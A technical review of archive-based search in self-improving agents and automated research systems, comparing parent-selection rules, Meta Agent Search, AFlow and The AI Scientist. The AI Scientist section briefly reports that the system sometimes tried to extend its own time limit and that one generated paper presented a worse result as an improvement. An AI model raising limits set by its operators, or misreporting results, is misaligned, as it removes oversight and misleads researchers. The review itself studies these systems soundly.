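# Archive-based open-ended search in self-improving agents and automated research systems

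## Why a search would keep solutions that are not the best

Archive-based open-ended search uses AI systems to look for better programs, better AI agents or new research ideas. The system keeps an archive of its earlier attempts and starts each new attempt from one of them, which need not be the best. The search is open-ended because it has no fixed end point and should keep producing new and useful variants for as long as it runs. In the systems covered here, a large language model writes the variants.

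A search might keep designs that are not the best because building on a worse design is sometimes the only practical way to reach a much better one. How often this happens has to be determined empirically, and it seems to vary a good deal from problem to problem. The drawback is that each attempt costs money, and money spent on an attempt that starts from a mediocre design cannot be spent on one that starts from the best.

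### The loop

Nearly all these systems run the same loop. The search program picks a stored variant, the parent, and a language model modifies it to produce a child. An evaluator, which may be a benchmark, a program or another model, scores the child. A storage rule then determines whether the child joins the archive. A variant's lineage is the chain of changes that led to it from the starting variant.

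The language model's weights are usually frozen during the search. When the variants are agents, the search changes the scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and workflow that turns a model into an agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. It started with one tool for running shell commands and one for editing files, and the search added features such as finer-grained file viewing and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best. The model normally works from more than the parent's code. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the modification step as a function of the parent and a set of evidence, which consists of stored records of what agents did on particular tasks and whether they succeeded.

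Archive-based systems differ in what they store. Zhang and colleagues store every child that runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. *SePO* (2026), a system that improves prompts, admits a child only if it scores at least as well as its parent, within an allowance for noise. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) is stricter and lets a child become a parent only if it beats its own parent. It keeps the other children on record as inspiration for later proposals.

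### Three ways to choose the parent

Greedy search always branches from the best-scoring variant found so far. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) define it formally in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. If H is the history of evaluated programs at a given step and S(x) is the score of program x, the next parent is the x in H with the largest S(x), so a program that never has the top score is never branched from.

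Latest-only search keeps a single variant, and each new working variant replaces it, whatever the score. There is nothing to go back to.

Archive search gives many stored variants a chance of becoming the parent. The simplest version draws uniformly from the whole archive. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) also lists "k-elite" selection, a uniform draw from the k best, and notes that real systems often mix several rules. When k is 1, k-elite selection is the same as greedy search, so archive search and greedy search differ in degree. Other systems weight the draw. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to pick high scorers that have few children so far.

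### A worked example

Suppose the best design found so far scores 20. One edit lowers the score to 18, and a second edit then raises it to 35. No other edit helps. The design at 20 is a local optimum because no single edit improves it, although a better design exists. The design at 18 is a stepping stone, a variant that is not the best but can lead to a better one. If each edit succeeds with probability 0.05 per attempt, it takes 1/0.05 = 20 attempts on average.

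Greedy search never branches from the design that scores 18, because 18 is never the best score. It reaches 35 only when a single attempt makes both edits, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and so takes about 400 attempts on average.

An archive search finds the design at 18 after about 20 attempts and stores it. If the search then splits its attempts evenly between the two parents, the second edit has a 0.025 chance per attempt and takes about 40 more attempts, for a total of about 60.

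Suppose instead that the design at 35 is one edit away from the design at 20, and the design at 18 doesn't lead to anything better. Greedy search then needs about 20 attempts. The archive search keeps both designs and spends half its attempts on the one at 18, so it needs about 40. An archive therefore helps when the path to a better design passes through worse ones, and otherwise it uses extra compute.

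The archive's advantage depends on how many worse designs lie on the path and how many useless variants the archive holds. With two worse designs on the path instead of one, greedy search needs about 8,000 attempts (1/0.05³), while an archive that divides its attempts evenly needs 20 + 40 + 60 = 120. But if the archive in the original example already holds nine useless variants and still chooses parents evenly, the first edit takes about 200 attempts and the second about 220. The total of 420 is no better than the roughly 400 that greedy search needs. This is why so much of the work on these systems goes into the rule for choosing parents.

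The storage rule matters just as much. Under the rule in *MetaSkill-Evolve*, the design that scored 18 could never become a parent, and in *SePO* it could do so only if the noise allowance covered the two-point drop. Such archives still spread the search over several lineages, so it doesn't depend on a single one, but they don't allow it to deliberately go through worse designs to reach better ones.

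The example probably overstates the archive's advantage because it assumes that the two edits arise independently, as they would under random mutation. A language model can plan a two-part change and make both edits in one attempt, so the odds for greedy search may be considerably better than 1 in 400.

Latest-only search would do very well in this example, needing only about 40 attempts, because it would accept the design at 18 at once and continue from there. But the example leaves out attempts that produce working but bad designs. Latest-only search accepts those too, and Zhang and colleagues found in their latest-only control that one poor self-modification made later improvements harder to achieve.

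Theory on older evolutionary algorithms gives qualified support for keeping worse solutions. In *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation*, Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues (2017) compared algorithms on landscapes with two peaks separated by a valley. An algorithm that never accepts a worse design has to jump the valley in a single step, while one that sometimes does can cross it in smaller steps. But accepting worse designs is not enough by itself. In *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima?*, Doerr (2020) studied an algorithm that discards all parents in every generation, using the most basic test function with a local optimum. Apart from minor terms, its expected running time was no shorter than that of the version that lets parents compete with their children. Unlike both kinds of algorithm, an archive can build on a worse design while keeping the better one.

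### How often the detour is needed

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, two agents in the lineage that led to the best agent scored below their parents. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' plain-language account, credits some of these weaker ancestors with features that led to later breakthroughs, as the stepping-stone argument predicts. But this is one lineage, selected afterwards because it produced the best agent, and scores on a limited set of tasks are noisy enough that a small drop may not mean the agent was worse.

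Gupta and colleagues ran the more systematic test, comparing 30 search set-ups on three mathematical construction problems, such as packing circles into a space, with four language models. Within each pairing of model and problem, every set-up had the same number of model calls, and the whole study used more than 3.1 million. Choosing parents from the top K programs instead of using only the best one gave no significant gain on any pairing. A plausible reason is that the top scorers are often close relatives of the best program, so the larger pool holds few programs that differ much from it.

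Sometimes drawing the parent from the entire history had a more mixed effect. It raised scores on some pairings of model and problem, including both of the larger models on a problem about placing points so that no triangle between them is too small, and lowered scores on others. The most consistent set-up used the best program 80 percent of the time and a random one from the history the other 20 percent. Its advantage over greedy search was significant when tested alone (p = 0.023) but not after correction for the number of set-ups tried (p = 0.678). Each set-up had only five runs per pairing, so the study could have missed modest effects, and its variants were short programs rather than agents. Even so, these results make it hard to assume that an archive automatically improves a search.

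Selecting starting points by score may not help much. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares elaborate evolutionary systems with two simple methods. One asks a model for many independent programs and takes the best at the end. The other generates programs in rounds and shows the model a few randomly chosen programs that ran successfully in the previous round. Both methods are competitive with the evolutionary systems, although neither uses scores to pick its starting points.

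### Where the idea comes from

The stepping-stone argument predates language models. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) argued that an objective that scores closeness to the goal does not necessarily reward the intermediate designs that lead there. They call a landscape "deceptive" when its scores steer the search the wrong way. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the person wearing it pulls. To escape, the person must push their fingers together, which looks like getting more stuck.

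Their remedy, novelty search, drops the objective and rewards a variant for behaving unlike earlier ones. In the 2008 experiment, a simulated robot had to cross a maze. Its behaviour was defined as the point where it ended up, and its novelty as the average distance from that point to the 15 nearest end points among current and archived robots. On a hard maze with tempting dead ends, novelty search solved the task in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for selection for closeness to the goal and 4 for random selection. On an easier maze, novelty search and selection for closeness always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, while selection for closeness needed about 56,000.

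The maze was designed to be deceptive, and the robot can end up in only a limited range of places, which keeps the space of novel behaviours small. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that novelty search won't solve every problem and that it has no tendency to refine a solution once it finds one.

In novelty search, the archive mainly serves as a record for comparison, and the parents come from a separate current population. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, combined the archive and the population in an algorithm called MAP-Elites. The user picks a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their range into a grid of cells, or niches. Each cell holds the best design found so far with those features. At every step, the algorithm picks a filled cell at random, modifies a copy of its design, and finds the cell that matches the child's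 features. The child is kept if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the design already there. A slow, tall robot can survive alongside a fast, short one because they are in different cells and don't compete. In the worked example, the design at 18 would survive only if the first edit also moved it into a different cell from the design at 20.

Mouret and Clune tested this on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns. With the same number of evaluations, the best network MAP-Elites found performed better than the best one from an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. They also traced the ancestry of four of the surviving designs and found that the lineages had passed through many distant parts of the grid. Mouret and Clune described their data as preliminary.

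Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) later provided firmer but narrower evidence with a proof in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*. They compared MAP-Elites with an algorithm that keeps an equally large population but always discards the lowest scorer. The two differ only in which solutions compete with each other. One problem was to choose a limited number of items whose combined value shows diminishing returns, and MAP-Elites had one cell for each set size. On this problem, MAP-Elites reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value in expected polynomial time, while on some instances the other algorithm needs exponential time to reach roughly half. Both keep many solutions, so the gain comes from protecting different kinds of solution, not from the population's size.

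*Go-Explore* (2019) applied the same thinking to places instead of designs, in video games where rewards are rare. In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues argued that learning algorithms lose track of promising places they have visited ("detachment"), or fail to get back to them because they keep taking exploratory actions on the way ("derailment"). Go-Explore stores the game states it has reached, grouped into cells of similar states. It picks a stored state, returns to it without exploring, often by restoring the simulator's saved state, and only then explores. It averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, against 11,618 for the best earlier method.

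Go-Explore's robot-arm experiment better isolates the effect of returning to stored states. A comparison algorithm used the same cells and received a bonus for visiting rare ones, but did not return to stored states. It never found a reward, even with 50 times as much training as Go-Explore's exploration took. Returning is easy when a simulator can save its state, and easier still when the search stores programs, which it can copy.

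### From proof to testing

Another precursor of self-improving agents, the program described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), needed no archive. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that switching to the new code now yields higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. Its initial code contains a problem solver, a formal description of its own hardware and software, a utility function that defines success, and a routine that searches for candidate rewrites and their proofs. When the routine finds a rewrite with such a proof, the program makes the rewrite.

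Schmidhuber stresses that this is not greedy, because the proof must show that rewriting the code now is better than leaving it alone, which includes the option of continuing to search and finding a better rewrite later. Relative to its axioms and resources, such a machine cannot get stuck in a local optimum. However, it must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that any sufficiently rich consistent system leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will also miss many provable ones.

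For agents built on language models, nobody has axioms from which to prove that a change will help. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The effect depends on how the model was trained and on the tasks at hand, and a tool tuned for one setting may confuse the agent in another, even though adding it sounds like an obvious gain. Their system therefore makes the change and runs the new agent on a coding benchmark.

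Testing makes self-modification practical, but it gives up the guarantee that a proof would provide. A benchmark measures a variant's current performance but not what its descendants might become, so a search that follows test scores can end up at a local optimum. Zhang and colleagues give this as their reason for adding an archive. They also assume that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is better at modifying itself, which a Gödel machine would have had to prove.

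## Automated Design of Agentic Systems: a fixed designer with a growing library

Meta Agent Search was one of the first systems to run this loop on whole agents written in code. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes a meta agent that writes other agents but never changes itself. These task agents answer exam questions or solve puzzles, and do not help design their successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents edit themselves, came a year later. Its experiments include a control with a fixed editor that imitates the earlier design.

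Most earlier systems of this kind searched only over prompts. Meta Agent Search searches over agents written as Python functions that take a question and return an answer. Each function can call a language model any number of times, with any prompts, and pass the outputs from one call to the next. Python can express any computation, so in principle the search can reach any agent design. Hu and colleagues supply fewer than 100 lines of supporting code, mostly for querying the model and formatting prompts.

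### One iteration

The archive normally starts with five or seven hand-designed agents. One reasons step by step before answering, another samples five answers and combines them, and a third has several copies of the model debate.

1. The search program writes a prompt that contains a description of the benchmark, the supporting code, examples of common coding mistakes, and the whole archive with every agent's score. The prompt asks for an "interestingly new" agent and tells the meta agent to look for lessons and stepping stones in the earlier ones.
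2. The meta agent replies with its reasoning, a name for the new agent and the code.
3. The meta agent reviews its draft twice. In the first review it compares the draft with the archive, proposes a different design if the draft isn't novel, and fixes any errors it notices. In the second it checks the code against the list of common mistakes.
4. The search program runs the new agent on a set of validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent sees the error message and tries to repair the code, up to five times.
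5. The agent joins the archive along with its score, and there is no minimum score for entry.

No step in this loop selects a parent. The meta agent reads the archive and can borrow from one earlier agent, several or none, so a new agent has no definite lineage. A mediocre design stays visible for the rest of the run, but the search program doesn't reserve any attempts for building on it. It becomes a stepping stone only if the meta agent draws on it, and the prompt that contains it gets longer with every iteration.

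### Gains over hand-designed agents

Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the meta agent and the cheaper GPT-3.5 inside the task agents. They ran a separate 30-iteration search for each of four question-answering benchmarks, at about $300 a run, and scored the resulting agents on held-out questions. They compared these agents with seven hand-designed ones and a method that optimises only the prompt.

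| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Prompt optimisation | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, empty starting archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| Multilingual maths (MGSM) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| Many subjects (MMLU) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains are large in reading and maths but only three or four points on MMLU and GPQA, where the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of the MMLU and GPQA questions, and a scaffold cannot supply that knowledge.

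Hu and colleagues also ran a 25-iteration search on small puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids. The best discovered agent solved 13.7 percent of the 60 test puzzles and the best hand-designed one solved 8.0 percent, though the intervals overlap here too. The comparison somewhat overstates the search's advantage because they picked their top ARC agents by test score.

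Some of the designs transferred well. Agents found on MGSM reached 69.5 percent on another maths benchmark, GSM8K, where the best hand-designed agent reached 43.6. They also beat the hand-designed agents on reading comprehension, by up to six points, but not on graduate-level science. When Hu and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the ARC agents, one of them reached 48.3 percent, against 39.3 for the best hand-designed agent. The agent that had been best with GPT-3.5 scored only 38.7.

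That agent, the Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent, asks the model for five candidate programs for a puzzle and discards any that solve none of the example grids. In a further call, the model comments on each remaining program as a human reviewer might, and three "experts" comment on its efficiency, readability and simplicity. The agent then revises each program three times, ranks the programs by how many examples they solve, and passes the top three to a final call that writes the answer.

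The published code suggests that the elaborate feedback may matter less than the agent's name implies. To remove redundancy, the agent splits the combined comments into single words and keeps one copy of each, so the revising model receives unordered words instead of sentences. The agent also makes up to 41 model calls per puzzle, while the baseline that combines five sampled answers makes five or six. Some of the agent's advantage probably comes from trying more programs and checking them against the examples.

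Hu and colleagues trace the feedback mechanism to ideas that appeared separately in iterations 5, 11 and 12, which they present as stepping stones. The history is consistent with this, but GPT-4o might have combined feedback and expert roles without seeing the earlier agents, since its training data surely covered both. The paper doesn't include a search without the growing archive, which would have tested this. The closest experiment started with an empty archive and did 14 points better on maths. Hu and colleagues suspect that the lack of ready-made patterns led to broader exploration. If so, showing a designer earlier work can also hold it back.

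### What happens when the designer sees less

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, ran the missing comparison. They kept the loop, the four question-answering benchmarks, the pairing of GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 and the 30 iterations, and varied only which part of the archive the meta agent saw:

- **Cumulative:** every earlier agent, as in Meta Agent Search.
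- **Parallel:** only the seven hand-designed starting agents, so the designer never learns from its own work.
- **Evolutionary:** the seven best-scoring agents found so far.

They repeated each search three times. In each run they chose the agent with the best training score and tested it on held-out questions, with these average results:

| Benchmark | Best starting agent | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
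|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The designer did worse on all four benchmarks when it was shown everything it had made than when it was shown none of its own work. Most of the difference comes from MGSM, and with three runs the smaller gaps could easily be noise. But the results show no sign that the full archive helped, and Meta Agent Search's gains over hand-designed agents don't seem to depend on it.

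El and colleagues conclude that selecting the best earlier agents improves the search. Their training scores support this, with the 15 best agents of a run averaging 53.1 under the evolutionary rule, 51.2 under the parallel one and 44.0 under the cumulative one. In the held-out results, however, the evolutionary rule's average is slightly below the parallel one's, and its whole advantage over the cumulative rule comes from MGSM.

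It is less clear why the full archive does so badly. The 15 best cumulative agents averaged 20.7 percent on GPQA, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so some of them must have been close to broken. A long prompt full of elaborate designs may have led the meta agent to write complicated code that often failed. The cumulative agents were also the most expensive to run.

An archive might still be worth keeping if its agents were good at different things, since a system could then send each question to the most suitable one. El and colleagues tested this by comparing which training questions each agent got right. Evolutionary agents tended to be the most alike and cumulative agents the least, though the measure also makes weak agents look dissimilar. They also measured coverage, the share of questions that at least one of the 90 agents from three runs could answer.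 It averaged 95.9 percent for parallel agents, 94.4 for evolutionary and 94.2 for cumulative. Coverage means little on multiple-choice benchmarks, where 90 agents guessing at random would cover nearly every question. It is more informative on MGSM, which has open answers. Parallel agents covered 95.3 percent of that benchmark and cumulative agents 89.1, so the search produced a wider range of useful agents when it ignored its earlier designs.

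El and colleagues also asked when a search pays for itself. Suppose the search costs D, the new agent costs c per question and answers a share a correctly, and the best starting agent costs c₀ and answers a share a₀ correctly. The two have the same cost per correct answer after

n = D / (a·c₀/a₀ − c)

questions. The term a·c₀/a₀ is what the starting agent would spend to produce as many correct answers as the new agent gives per question. If the new agent costs more than that, it never catches up. With parallel designs, the break-even point was about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU. On the other two benchmarks, and under the other two rules on all four, the search never paid for itself. This way of counting treats a wrong answer as nothing worse than wasted money, so it suits tasks where someone can check answers cheaply. Where mistakes are costly, a more accurate agent may be worth buying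 even at a higher price per correct answer.

### AFlow's tree search

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, put an explicit selection rule in place of the full reading list. AFlow arranges its workflows, which are again programs that call a language model, in a tree. In each round it draws a parent from the top scorers and the blank starting template. If n workflows are in the draw, workflow i has probability

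P(i) = 0.2/n + 0.8 · exp(0.4(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(0.4(sⱼ − s_max)),

where sᵢ is its score and s_max is the best score. The first term gives every workflow in the draw some chance, and the second favours high scorers. With scores in percentage points, a workflow five points behind the leader gets about 14 percent of the leader's weight in the second term. The designer then sees the chosen parent, a record of which earlier changes to that parent helped or hurt, and logs of its answers.

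With GPT-4o mini as the task model, AFlow averaged 80.3 over six benchmarks, a plain call to the model 72.8, and Meta Agent Search 67.2. Meta Agent Search did worse than no scaffold, which suggests that Hu and colleagues' gains depended partly on the weakness of GPT-3.5. The comparison doesn't show how much the selection rule contributed, because AFlow also had ready-made components, such as one that combines several answers, and tested each workflow five times to reduce noise.

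### Designers that look things up

By 2026 many researchers were calling the scaffold a "harness", according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to Meta Agent Search, takes its name from that word. It also uses a fixed designer and no parent-selection rule, but the designer is a coding agent (Claude Code with Opus 4.6) and the archive is a set of files. Each earlier scaffold has a folder with its code, scores and execution traces (full records of its runs). The designer searches these files and chooses which ones to read. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per iteration.

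On a text-classification task, the median scaffold reached 50.0 percent accuracy when the designer could read the traces and 34.6 percent when it had only code and scores, roughly the information the designer had in Meta Agent Search. Adding written summaries to the code and scores gave 34.9 percent. Independent proposals with no history had a median of 34.0 percent, so an archive of code and scores again added almost nothing. Lee and colleagues did not try giving the designer the traces of only the latest scaffold, so the benefit may come from seeing detailed failures rather than from having a long history of them.

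Two later studies compared ways of giving a designer access to its history. *LabBook* (2026) describes a system that searches for programs, keeps a compact running notebook and chooses which past experiments to reread. On a delivery-routing problem, the system scored 0.99, compared with 0.88 when the prompt included every earlier program and result, 0.79 when it included the notebook and only the top-scoring experiment, and 0.67 for independent attempts without memory. Across all nine tasks, the full-history version cost more than twice as much without improving the overall result. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) similarly reports that, for an agent that designs reward functions, nearly every restriction on access to past observations hurt the search.

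In *LabBook*'s routing test, even putting the whole history in the prompt worked better than having no memory, the opposite of what El and colleagues found. Newer models may be better at using long prompts, and short programs may be easier to learn from than agents. El and colleagues' result is best read as a finding about one way of presenting an archive to 2024 models.

### Search or more attempts

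Even with a better-informed designer, scaffold search can do worse than a simpler use of the same compute. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffold search with repeated sampling on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with a budget of five rounds for each method. In the search, a meta agent read an analysis of all earlier rounds. With the tasks' own tests available as feedback, the starting scaffold solved 67.6 percent of tasks on average over three models, and the best scaffold from the search solved 69.7 percent. Making five attempts with the starting scaffold and keeping any that passed the tests solved 82.0 percent.

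Repeated sampling has an unfair advantage in that setting because a user with a new task usually has no such tests. A reusable scaffold should help on tasks the search has never seen, so Wang and colleagues also ran the search on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose a scaffold, and tested it on the remaining 34. The starting scaffold and the new one both averaged 63.2 percent. The search ran for only five rounds, and most of these tasks may need little more than a command line and a capable model.

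Long games gave a very different result. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, Wang and colleagues let the agent rewrite its memory, skills and tools during play. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 on average this way, compared with 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and the same number of actions. The agents wrote tools for comparing frames and marking routes, which a general-purpose scaffold probably wouldn't include. Each scaffold was specific to one game, though, so the result is evidence for adapting a scaffold to its task, but it doesn't show that a library of designs would carry over to other tasks.

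A scaffold can score higher on held-out tasks without being better designed. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) splits the gains from scaffold search into overfitting, extra compute per task and a remainder that might reflect better design. In many settings, overfitting and extra compute explain a large share of the gains. A scaffold that makes eight times as many model calls may well score higher on new questions too, and part of the lead of Hu and colleagues' best ARC agent, which makes 41 calls per puzzle, could come from those extra calls.

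## The AI Scientist and research agents: archives of ideas and experiments

An archive can hold research ideas and experiments as well as agents. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe a system that generates ideas for machine-learning research, runs the experiments, and writes and reviews a paper on each idea, for about $10 to $15 per paper. They designed it as an open-ended loop in which finished papers and their reviews join an archive that later ideas can build on. In the reported experiments, however, the system generated its ideas in one batch before any reviews came in, so the archive held only proposals.

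### From an idea to a reviewed paper

A person supplies a small working codebase, such as a script that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare, and one or two example ideas. The model reads the archive, proposes another idea with a description and an experiment plan, and scores it for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It revises the idea over several rounds and adds it to the archive. As in Meta Agent Search, no rule selects a parent. After generating about 50 ideas, the model searches a database of scientific papers and discards any idea too close to published work.

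For each remaining idea, a coding assistant edits the codebase and runs up to five experiments, taking notes after each one to plan the next. If the code crashes or runs out of time, the assistant can attempt up to four repairs. In some runs, it tried to extend the time limit instead of making the code faster. After the experiments, the assistant writes the paper section by section from its notes and plots. A separate reviewer built on GPT-4o then scores the paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

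Only the proposals and the model's own scores for them could influence later ideas:

| Output | Where it went in the reported runs |
|---|---|
| Idea, plan and self-assigned scores | Into the archive, where the model saw them when it proposed later ideas |
| Result of the literature check | Removed ideas once the batch was complete |
| Experiment results and notes | Into the next experiment on the same idea, then into the paper |
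| Review | Stayed with the finished paper |

The self-assigned scores were therefore the archive's only measure of quality, and they were probably too generous. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the model tends to overrate its ideas. In the case they examine most closely, the model gave its idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for both feasibility and novelty, but the automated reviewer gave the finished paper 5 out of 10 and recommended rejection.

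The AI Scientist turned 83 of 154 ideas into finished papers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the best papers of the four models tested. Average review scores on the three research topics ranged from 3.4 to 4.1, while accepted NeurIPS papers average about 6.

Lu and colleagues saw no drop in average review scores when they left the reviews out of the archive. This suggests that the feedback would have added little, at least over 50 small projects. The automated reviewer's scores are also a weak signal. On 500 real conference submissions, their correlation with the average human score was only 0.18, although the correlation between two human reviewers was even lower, at 0.14.

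Feeding the papers themselves back into the archive could even do harm. One paper described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement" on a measure where lower is better. Later ideas could then build on a failed experiment that was reported as a success.

### Version 2 searches a tree of experiments

In version 1 of The AI Scientist, each change to the code built on the experiment just before it, which is close to latest-only search. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) say in *The AI Scientist-v2* that this often led to short-sighted experiments. Version 2 stores experiments in a tree and can return to earlier ones. It also writes its own starting code, so a person no longer has to supply a codebase.

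Each node in the tree contains an experiment's script and plan, its results and figures, any error message, and comments from other models. The system marks a node as buggy if the code crashes or if a model that can read images finds a fault in the figures, such as a missing legend. All other nodes count as non-buggy.

In each round, the system picks several nodes and creates a child from each. With a preset probability it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise it picks the non-buggy node that a language model judges most promising, based on the measured results, the course of training and the quality of the plots.

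Some nodes have special purposes. Hyperparameter nodes try different training settings, and ablation nodes remove or change one component to see how much it matters. Replication nodes repeat an experiment with different random seeds. Aggregation nodes combine the replication results into figures with averages and standard deviations, without running any experiments themselves.

The search has four stages: building a prototype, tuning it, carrying out the main research plan and running ablations. Each stage grows its own tree. At the end of a stage, a language model chooses the best node as the root of the next tree, and the search abandons the other branches.

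This tree search is much greedier than its name suggests. Yamada and colleagues say that human scientists collect stepping stones, but in their system a working experiment with mediocre results gets child nodes only if the judging model ranks it near the top. If it hasn't led to the best node by the end of the stage, it cannot lead to anything later. The tree's main advantage over version 1 may be that one bad change no longer spoils everything after it.

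A journal version, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in March 2026. It reports that the automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers when the search had a larger budget of nodes. The comparison covered four budgets, up to about 30 nodes, with 30 papers at each. More experiments seem to produce better papers, but the comparison doesn't include a linear search with the same number of experiments, so it cannot separate the effect of the tree from that of extra compute. Scores were also higher for papers produced with newer underlying models, and model release date explained about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517).

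### One paper passes peer review

Yamada and colleagues submitted three of version 2's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance. The team then withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

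The system generated about 40 ideas, and the researchers chose three. They ran each idea several times with different random seeds and submitted the best manuscript for each. Nobody edited the text or the code, but because people did so much of the selecting, the result is weak evidence about the quality of a typical output. Yamada and colleagues say they were not trying to measure that.

The workshop was also not very selective, accepting about 70 percent of submissions. At that rate, three average papers would have a 97 percent chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³) if acceptances are independent. One of the system's three papers was accepted, which is below the workshop's average rate, though three papers are too few to show much.

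The successful paper tested whether penalising large changes between successive internal representations during training helps neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways more reliably, and found no significant benefit. Yamada and colleagues checked the code and found an overlap of about 57 percent between the training and test data. The workshop's reviewers had seen only the paper, not the code. Yamada and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

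### How much the search policy matters

Papers are hard to score, so better evidence on search policies comes from tasks with measurable results. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) consists of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent gets the data and a description of the task, trains models and submits predictions. It earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score would have placed high enough among the human competitors. Many studies use a "lite" version with 22 of the competitions, which takes less compute.

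*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025), a Meta study known as AIRA, uses MLE-bench lite to study two parts of a research agent separately. The search policy chooses which stored solution to work on next, and the operators are the prompts and procedures that turn it into a new one. The study starts from AIDE, an agent that keeps a tree of Python scripts and had the best result in the original MLE-bench paper. AIDE has operators for drafting, debugging and improving solutions, and for summarising earlier attempts. Its search is greedy except when it visits broken scripts to repair them.

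Toledo and colleagues compared greedy search with two alternatives. Evolutionary search keeps a population of solutions and can combine two of them. Monte Carlo tree search balances a branch's results against how little the search has explored it. In its standard form, it picks the child with the highest value of

Q + c · √(ln N / n),

where Q is the average score of the attempts made through that child, n is the number of those attempts, N is the number made through its parent, and c sets the weight on exploration. Suppose c is 0.25 and the search has visited the parent 20 times. A child that averages 0.80 over 15 visits gets a value of 0.912, and a child that averages 0.70 over 4 visits gets 0.916. The weaker child gets the next attempt, which greedy search would not allow.

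With AIDE's operators, these more elaborate policies didn't help much. *AIRA₂* (2026), the follow-up study, describes the earlier result as no statistically significant improvement over greedy search. Toledo and colleagues concluded that the operators were the bottleneck and wrote new ones, with three main changes:

- **Memory:** AIDE adds a summary of all earlier designs to every drafting or improvement prompt. The new operators show only the other children of the same parent. When debugging, they show the full chain of earlier repairs, so that the agent doesn't undo a fix and then make it again.
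- **Complexity:** The prompt asks for simple solutions at first and more advanced ones once a parent has several children.
- **Reasoning:** The prompt encourages the model to think at length before answering. The new operators as a whole roughly doubled the amount of text the model generated.

The best pairing, Monte Carlo tree search with the new operators, raised the medal rate on MLE-bench lite from 39.6 to 47.7 percent. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, the same group later tested greedy search and tree search, both with the new operators and DeepSeek R1 (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025). Greedy search won medals in 45.5 percent of attempts and tree search in 47.0 percent. Roughly six of the eight points therefore seem to come from the operators, and one or two from the search policy. With 22 competitions and 10 runs of each, the 1.5-point difference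 is about three medals in 220 attempts.

The software and hardware around the agent mattered at least as much. When Toledo and colleagues ran AIDE in their own environment, its medal rate was 10.68 points higher than the published figure. Faster hardware may explain part of the difference, since they gave each agent an H200 GPU, while the benchmark's standard set-up uses a much smaller A10.

The stored history may still be useful. Changing the memory operator changes which part of the history the model sees, and El and colleagues' experiments on agent design also found that showing a model the full history can hurt performance. But the AIRA results give little support to the idea that research agents do much better when they branch from solutions other than the best.

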